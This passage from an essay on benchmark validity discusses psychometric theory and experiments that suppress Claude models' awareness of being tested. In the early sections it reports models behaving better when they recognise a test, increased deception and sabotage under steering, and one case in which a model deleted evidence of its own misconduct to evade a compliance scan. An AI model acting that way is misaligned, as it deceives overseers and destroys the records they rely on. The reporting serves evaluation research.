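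Yet steering four of the models towards "evaluation" raised the average rating by about 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. A direction can therefore influence what a model writes about tests while explaining very little of the ordinary variation. This matters for bias because a cause biases a test only if it operates when the model takes the test normally.

### Suppressing the direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5

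Heidari and colleagues measured what models wrote about being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), released with the model, also measures what the model did. It uses 14 directions that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. One of these features responds to fake or suspicious content and became more active on alignment tests during training. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

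The researchers subtracted one direction at a time at every token. They adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without making the model incoherent, and excluded garbled responses. The table shows the results on three tests:

| Test | Responses that mention a test, without steering | Misconduct without steering | Misconduct with a direction inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
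| Artificial temptations, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the artificial temptations, all 14 directions reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but most either left misconduct unchanged or raised it to between 1% and 5%. Ten random features, subtracted at the same strength as the chosen ones, produced no misconduct and reduced mentions of a test by less. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time on these prompts without steering, and over 40% of the time on the sabotage test.

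Anthropic also ran 50 longer scenarios in which another model simulated the user and the environment. Inhibiting several of the directions made the model behave worse, and the largest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to inhibition, and with some directions inhibited it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 on the artificial temptations. Anthropic concludes that awareness of the test explains some, but not all, of the improvement over older models. The financial-crimes result supports this, since the model rarely mentioned a test there and still behaved well.

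The artificial temptations closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, so a score of 0% could also partly reflect practice with such scenarios. Subtracting a direction for awareness of being tested wouldn't remove that effect.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the inhibition experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes Anthropic's finding of "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour in Opus 4.6. The effects also seem modest in Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, although Anthropic found that it mentioned tests more often than earlier models and that its internal activations largely distinguished tests from real use. However, *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports second-hand that suppressing awareness of being tested increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7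 than in its predecessors.

It is hard even to establish how often a model recognises a test. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8: The System Card* (2026), Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 did, but its automated audits suggested the opposite. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 recognises tests at significant rates but doesn't always say so, so counting the responses that mention a test will understate how often the model recognises one.

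### What else the directions may carry

The comparison with random features makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the Sonnet 4.5 results. It is a weaker control for the four directions derived from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic didn't scale those directions to the same size as the features. The comparison also can't show that a chosen direction represents only awareness of being tested.

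Anthropic considers it unlikely that a direction combines awareness of being tested with ethical behaviour, because the pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad conduct and the features don't appear to represent ethics. But a direction could include something less obviously moral, such as caution. A model that is less alert to fake content may be less likely to notice either a test or a user planning a fraud. Awareness of a test may also be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse, which would make its results harder to interpret.

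Other experiments show that steering a model along directions with no obvious connection to tests can change its behavior. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes steering along directions for emotions and character traits. Steering toward calm and relaxation made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering toward frustration or a perfectionist character had the opposite effect.

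In one of Anthropic's examples from Sonnet 4.5, the model may have misbehaved because it deliberated less. The model learned from a company's emails that a compliance scan would soon uncover its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence unnoticed. Normally it explained at length why it would not. With a testing direction inhibited, it worked through its routine tasks and deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have put the model into a mode of taking whatever actions were available, or may have slightly impaired its reasoning. Either effect could increase misconduct even if reduced awareness of the test played no part.

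Researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether the same steering makes the model worse at spotting fraud in ordinary documents, where it doesn't matter whether the situation is a test. They could also steer along directions for caution that are unrelated to testing. If this caused the same misconduct, the case for awareness as the cause would be much weaker.

Anthropic measured the four features that had become more active in training across 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among responses that didn't mention a test, these features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. This is limited evidence that they contribute to good behaviour in normal operation, and they explain little of the variation between responses.

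Failed steering is also ambiguous. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis from the University of Tübingen, finds that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. If Sonnet 4.5 represents testing in several ways, subtracting one direction at a time may leave most of its awareness in place, and the measured effects would then be too small.

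### Whether contamination makes a test invalid

Many validity theorists would not call a test valid if practice or awareness of being tested strongly affected its scores. Messick counted construct-irrelevant variance, or score differences that come from something other than the construct, among the main threats to validity. On this view, bias is one way for a test to lack validity, and calling a heavily contaminated test "valid" defeats the ordinary purpose of the word.

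On the causal account, MMLU can be a valid test of knowledge among models that can handle its format, but it is biased in favour of those with more practice. A follower of Messick would reject the conclusion that newer models know more, because much of their lead comes from skill at multiple-choice questions. These judgements are compatible, because knowledge can affect scores even when much of the difference between models' scores comes from something else.

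GSM8K raises the same difficulty for the views. If mathematical reasoning includes knowing how to approach word problems, then part of the gain from practice is a real improvement in the attribute, not bias or contamination. Deciding how much of the 19-point lead to discount requires first saying more exactly what the test is for.

Whether awareness of being tested biases an alignment test depends on the attribute the test is meant to measure. Awareness isn't a source of bias if that attribute is how a model behaves when it recognises a test, but developers want to know how the model will behave in real use. On the causal account, an alignment test can be valid for that tendency and still make models look too well behaved, provided the tendency also affects the score. If awareness kept misconduct at zero in every model, a dangerous model and a safe one would get the same score, and the test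 would be invalid on both views. The results for Sonnet 4.5 don't suggest an effect that extreme, but they also don't show how large the bias is in real use.

Messick's followers would object to being reassured by such a score even in a milder case. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness in that model and that some of its verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but accepts that this doesn't show the model is unsafe. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

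The causal account usefully separates two faults that need different remedies. If both the attribute and practice affect the scores, giving every model the same practice may be enough. If the attribute has no effect on the scores, researchers need a different test. However, the example with practice and knowledge shows that a test can be valid in this sense and still rank two models in the wrong order. Anyone who calls a benchmark valid on the causal account should therefore also report which other causes affect its scores, and by how much.

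## Factors found across many models, and causes within one model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked why some models outscore others, while Anthropic's steering experiments changed the behaviour of a single model. Both look for causes of scores, but a factor that explains the differences between models need not have a causal effect inside any one of them.

Psychologists faced this problem before language models existed. They give many people several tests once, find that people who score high on one test tend to score high on the others, and explain the pattern by a factor, a hidden variable on which people are supposed to differ. General intelligence is the best-known example. The pattern across people does not by itself show that each person's intelligence produces that person's answers.

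### Einstein's intelligence

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that this last step is a mistake. Psychologists usually fit a factor model to the scores of many people at a single point in time, and such a model implies only that people at different positions on the factor have different expected scores. It doesn't support the paper's example claim that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence, because that claim treats intelligence as something that acted inside Einstein.

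A cause has to vary together with its effect, so, in their words, "a constant cannot be a cause". In the usual model, each person has one fixed position on the factor, so Einstein's intelligence can't vary together with his answers and therefore can't cause them.

One reply is that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent. People reason this way about other causes. For example, they say that striking a match caused a fire if the house would not have burned down otherwise. Borsboom and colleagues answer that the claim about Einstein makes sense only as a comparison with somebody else. It then means "if Einstein had had John's level of intelligence, he would have scored lower", where John is another test taker. This is a roundabout way of saying that Einstein outscored John because he was more intelligent.

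They also imagine Einstein working on a test item, the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. A psychologist could describe this in terms of perception, working memory, long-term memory and insight, without mentioning intelligence. Intelligence isn't shorthand for the process either, because the process differs from person to person. Two equally intelligent people may fail the same item, one because he can't remember a series of patterns and the other because he can't imagine shapes rotating.

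For height, a difference between two people is of the same kind as a change in one person. Platform shoes would have made Einstein taller and let him reach the upper shelves of a library, and for that purpose he would have been interchangeable with a taller person. Nobody has shown that the same holds for intelligence.

### One structure for everyone, or many

Local homogeneity is the assumption that the same factor model holds within each individual as across individuals. It doesn't follow from the other assumptions of a factor model, and it is practically untestable in people. Suppose that 70% of people at John's level of intelligence answer an item correctly. Each of them might have a 70% chance of success, or 70% of them might always succeed and the rest always fail. To find out which is true, a psychologist would have to ask John the same question many times and wipe his memory after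 each attempt.

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times, because it keeps no memory of the question between separate runs. If its answers are sampled at random, they can count how often it succeeds. This shows only the model's chance of success with its present weights, not how its scores would change together if its ability changed.

Those changes can be very unlike the differences between individuals. Skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, but a typist who speeds up usually makes more mistakes. Borsboom and colleagues also describe simulations by Peter Molenaar and his co-workers, who gave each simulated person a different structure, so that one person's scores followed a single factor over time, another's followed two, and so on. When the researchers compared everyone at one moment, a model with one or two factors fitted excellently,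 even if most of the individuals had some other structure. Data from a single moment don't show how one person's scores change together.

Borsboom and colleagues therefore sort psychological constructs by how they relate to individuals:

| Type of construct | Differences between individuals | Changes within an individual | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally homogeneous | One structure | The same structure in everyone | Arousal or mood |
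| Locally heterogeneous | One structure | Different structures in different people | Distress, if it has one dimension in some people and several in others |
| Locally irrelevant | One structure | No systematic change | A perfectly stable trait |

A locally irrelevant construct may describe real differences between people, but it doesn't explain what any one of them does. "Irrelevant" is not meant as a criticism. Borsboom and colleagues find it slightly embarrassing that psychologists can't say with enough certainty which type intelligence or most personality traits belong to.

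A language model's lasting abilities are locally irrelevant while its weights stay fixed. Its internal states change from prompt to prompt, as Othello-GPT's representation of the board did, but an ability that depends only on the weights changes only when somebody retrains or alters the model.

This restricts the definition of validity that Borsboom and colleagues gave in 2004 by requiring the attribute and the scores to vary over the same domain. Differences in reasoning among fifty models can cause differences among their scores, but reasoning can cause a drop in one model's score after an ablation only if that model's reasoning changes. A test could therefore be valid for comparing models and still be a poor measure of changes in one of them.

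### Can a cause exist only between individuals?

Weinberger objected in 2015 to the idea of a cause that operates between people but within none of them. On this objection, a variable that is a cause in a population must also be a cause in some part of it, and ultimately in at least one person.

Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that a position on a factor is relative. If John's intelligence score is 1 on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, this means only that about 84% of people score below him. There are two ways to lower his score to 0. A researcher could somehow make John less intelligent, or could leave him alone and change the population until its average is where John is:

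John's new score = (1 − new average) / standard deviation = (1 − 1) / 1 = 0

If John's test score is also expressed relative to the population, it falls too, even though nothing about him has changed. Borsboom compares this with a bicycle race. Vincenzo Nibali would not have won the 2014 Tour de France if he had finished second, but he could have finished second because somebody else rode faster.

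The same thing happens on leaderboards, where a model drops several places when stronger models arrive, although its weights don't change. Ablation can't reveal much about a relative property like this. Borsboom doesn't find the purely relative reading plausible or desirable, and he points out that on that reading the search for genes for intelligence or for the neural basis of personality makes little sense. He claims only that accepting a factor model doesn't require believing in a cause inside the individual, so evidence for such a cause has to come from elsewhere.

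### What factor studies of language models infer

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 base models from 21 families on benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. A family is a set of models that a developer trains in much the same way at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

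Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores, called components, that capture the most variation among models. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, which they call "general capability". They call the second "reasoning", because it emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third "programming".

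Their theory connects these components to the computation used in training:

capability = θ × log(training computation) + ν

The numbers θ and ν are the same for all models in a family but differ between families, since some developers get more out of the same computation. Within families, this line accounted for more than 90% of the variation in general capability (R² > 0.9).

The components also predicted results on other tests. Ruan and colleagues usually fitted their formulas to 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2, then used the formulas to predict the performance of 30 larger models. In a separate analysis of chat models, they predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of multi-step tasks, such as those an AI agent performs, from the scores of models that did much worse.

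This is impressive as prediction, but some of their conclusions are causal. They write that their method identifies programming capabilities as "driving agent performance", because the programming benchmark received a large weight in the formula. That weight reflects differences between models. Those that program better also tend to do better as agents, but it doesn't follow that improving one model's programming would make it a better agent. Developers who train on a lot of code may also train on other material that helps with long tasks.

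The components can't be causes of the benchmark scores, because Ruan and colleagues calculate them from those scores. As Borsboom and colleagues wrote in 2003, nobody can hold both that A causes B and that A is constructed out of B. A hidden ability might underlie a component, but the analysis doesn't establish this. It also doesn't establish whether the ability would be a matter of degree, because averages and correlations alone can't distinguish three continuous factors from four distinct types of model.

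A component that captures 80% of the variation among 77 models needn't be responsible for 80% of what happens when one of them answers a question. Similarly, if genes account for 90% of the variation in height among people, it doesn't follow that 90% of any one person's height is genetic.

Ruan and colleagues cite two studies with similar results. In one by Ilić, a single factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards. In the other, by Burnell and co-workers, three factors accounted for 82% of the variation on another collection of tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often a proxy for model size. For people, no single number known in advance predicts test scores as well as size does for models.

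Kearns fitted three kinds of statistical model to a large sample of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models:

- In an ordinary factor model, hidden abilities explain the scores, and size plays no part.
- In Ruan and colleagues' approach, components calculated from the scores stand in for abilities, with no allowance for errors of measurement.
- In Kearns's own structured capabilities model, size influences the abilities, and the abilities influence the scores, with some error.

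His model no longer had the dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It fitted better than the ordinary factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than Ruan and colleagues' approach. His model is an improvement because it treats size as a cause of ability rather than as the ability itself. But the data are still comparisons between networks. The arrows from abilities to scores are assumptions of the statistical model, and a better fit doesn't show that altering an ability inside one network would change its scores as the arrows imply.

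### A correlation of 0.9 and a selective ablation

An invented example shows how a strong factor across models can coexist with separate causes inside each of them. Suppose that scores on a knowledge test and a reasoning test follow these rules:

knowledge score = 50 + 9z + 3u

reasoning score = 40 + 9z + 3v

Here z is the logarithm of a model's training computation, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The numbers u and v stand for everything else that affects each score, such as the choice of training data. They are on the same scale as z, and all three are unrelated to one another.

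Each score has a variance of 9² + 3² = 90, and the two scores share 9² = 81 of it, so they correlate at 81 / 90 = 0.9. In a principal component analysis, the first component would account for 95% of the variation, and a researcher might well call it general ability.

Take a model with z = 1, u = 0 and v = 0. It scores 59 on knowledge and 49 on reasoning. Suppose training has improved two separate sets of weights, one that stores facts and one that carries out inferences. When researchers ablate the first set, the knowledge score falls to 39 and the reasoning score to 48.

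The ablation seems to contradict the correlation, but the two findings answer different questions. If someone picks another model from the population with a knowledge score of 39, its expected reasoning score is

40 + 0.9 × (39 − 50) ≈ 30

A model with such a low knowledge score probably had less training computation, which would have held back its reasoning too. The ablated model had all its training and then lost one product of that training, so its reasoning score stays at 48. Both numbers are correct, just as fast typists make few mistakes even though speeding up causes a typist to make more.

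The findings would conflict only if the general ability were claimed to be a single mechanism that produces both scores in every model. Damaging that mechanism should lower both scores. Subject to the usual worries about sensitivity and repair, an ablation that lowered only one would count against that claim, but not against the claim that models with higher knowledge scores tend to reason better.

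An ability can also be essential within every model without appearing as a factor across models. AlKhamissi and colleagues found units that language models need for any task given in words. If all the models on a leaderboard read English about equally well, reading will contribute nothing to the differences between their scores. No factor analysis will then detect it, even though removing it from any one model would ruin all of that model's scores.

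Training with more computation may improve language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning without making them one ability. This may explain why factor studies across models find one dominant component, even though Han and colleagues could disable the four abilities fairly separately.

### Experiments that could connect the two levels

Repeating the same intervention in many models is the most direct approach. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this with ten models, and removing the units for hard arithmetic impaired mathematics as expected in only three. Mathematical ability might therefore be locally heterogeneous, meaning that its internal structure differs between models, but the method may instead have picked the wrong units in the other seven.

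Results for individual models matter more here than averages. An average fall of 30 points could mean that every model lost 30, or that half of them lost 60 and the others nothing. *Benchmark Profiling* reports agreement between its three models, but its measure can give the same value for opposite profiles, so this doesn't settle whether the models are alike either.

Researchers can also follow one model through training by testing its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. This resembles how the psychologist Raymond Cattell applied factor analysis to repeated measurements of one person in the 1950s. Sutter and colleagues did something similar with a Pythia model's activations and found that the fit between the activations and a simple algorithm improved roughly in step with the model's success at the task.

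Nearly everything improves during training, so knowledge and reasoning scores can rise together without depending on one ability, just as a child's height and vocabulary grow together without either causing the other. Comparing the changes in the scores from one checkpoint to the next would be more informative than comparing their levels. If knowledge and reasoning do depend on one ability, a stretch of training that improves one unusually fast should usually improve the other unusually fast too. An ablation at each checkpoint could then show whether the two scores come to depend on the same weights.

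The model families in Ruan and colleagues' study can't replace checkpoints of a single model. Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B are separate networks that had similar training, so comparing them can show what tends to accompany a difference in size, but not what happens when one network changes.

Comparing copies of a model trained from different random seeds would rule out computation as an explanation for the correlation. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights, so copies with the same design, data and computation can still differ slightly. In the invented example, z would be the same for every copy, so only u and v would vary and the correlation of 0.9 would fall to zero. If instead one shared ability caused both scores and varied at all between the copies, some correlation should remain.

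This comparison needs many copies and precise tests, because the differences between copies may be small. With 20 copies, two unrelated scores will correlate beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty. Training 20 large models would be expensive, so small models are the more realistic place to start.

Controlled changes to the training data allow a more selective intervention. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents on certain biology topics, and Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording and order of their invented biographies. Both teams chose which data each model received, so they didn't have to guess why the models differed. These experiments still compare separately trained networks, but the networks in each pair had the same design, so the results come close to showing how the data would affect any one network of that kind.

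Changing the amount of computation is less useful for this purpose. It is a clear example of what Baumgartner and Gebharter call a fat-handed intervention, because it improves knowledge, reasoning and much else at once. An experimenter who doubled the computation and saw both scores rise would learn that computation matters, but not whether the effect came through one ability or several.

### Could a model's ability be like height?

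One possible objection is that the Einstein argument depends on a limitation that doesn't apply to language models. Nobody knows how to make Einstein slightly less intelligent and leave him otherwise the same. But researchers can train a model further, damage it, steer it and restore it, so "if this model had reasoned better" needn't be a disguised comparison with another model. On this view, ability in a language model would be more like height than like human intelligence.

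The objection is right that once researchers can change the attribute, it is no longer constant, so the argument that a constant can't be a cause no longer applies. But researchers may be able to change a model without being able to move it along the dimension on which models differ. In the invented example, the ablation lowered the knowledge score to 39 but left a reasoning score of 48. Few ordinary models would have that combination, so the ablation moved the model off that dimension.

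Ability is like height only if a model that researchers have moved to a given level of ability is interchangeable with one that was already at that level. Suppose they train a weak model until its score on one reasoning test matches a stronger model's. The two models should then also match on other reasoning tests, including tests in unfamiliar formats, and similar interventions should have similar effects on both. The trained model's scores on tests of other things should change no more than necessary. Different ways of raising reasoning ability, such as further training and steering, should produce the same pattern of scores, just as a person can reach the same shelf whether the height comes from shoes or long legs.

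Practice at the test task comes closest to passing such a test. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave some older models practice, those models gained a lead much like the one newer models already had, and equal practice nearly removed both leads. Giving a model more practice therefore had much the same effect as the existing difference between models. However, practice isn't what the test tasks are meant to measure.

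For reasoning, the scale itself is another obstacle. Unlike a person's height in metres, a model's score on Ruan and colleagues' general capability component depends on which other models were included, because the sample determines the component's weights. Their sample dates from 2024 or earlier. Adding many models trained for a special purpose could change the weights, and therefore the scores of models that had not themselves changed.

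Ruan and colleagues partly address this by expressing capability as the amount of computation a Llama 2 model would need to perform equally well. These units are easier to interpret, but they still describe a model by comparing it with other models. A scale that worked like metres would have to be based on something researchers can identify inside a network without using the benchmark scores, and they would have to show that it affects those scores in the same way across many models.
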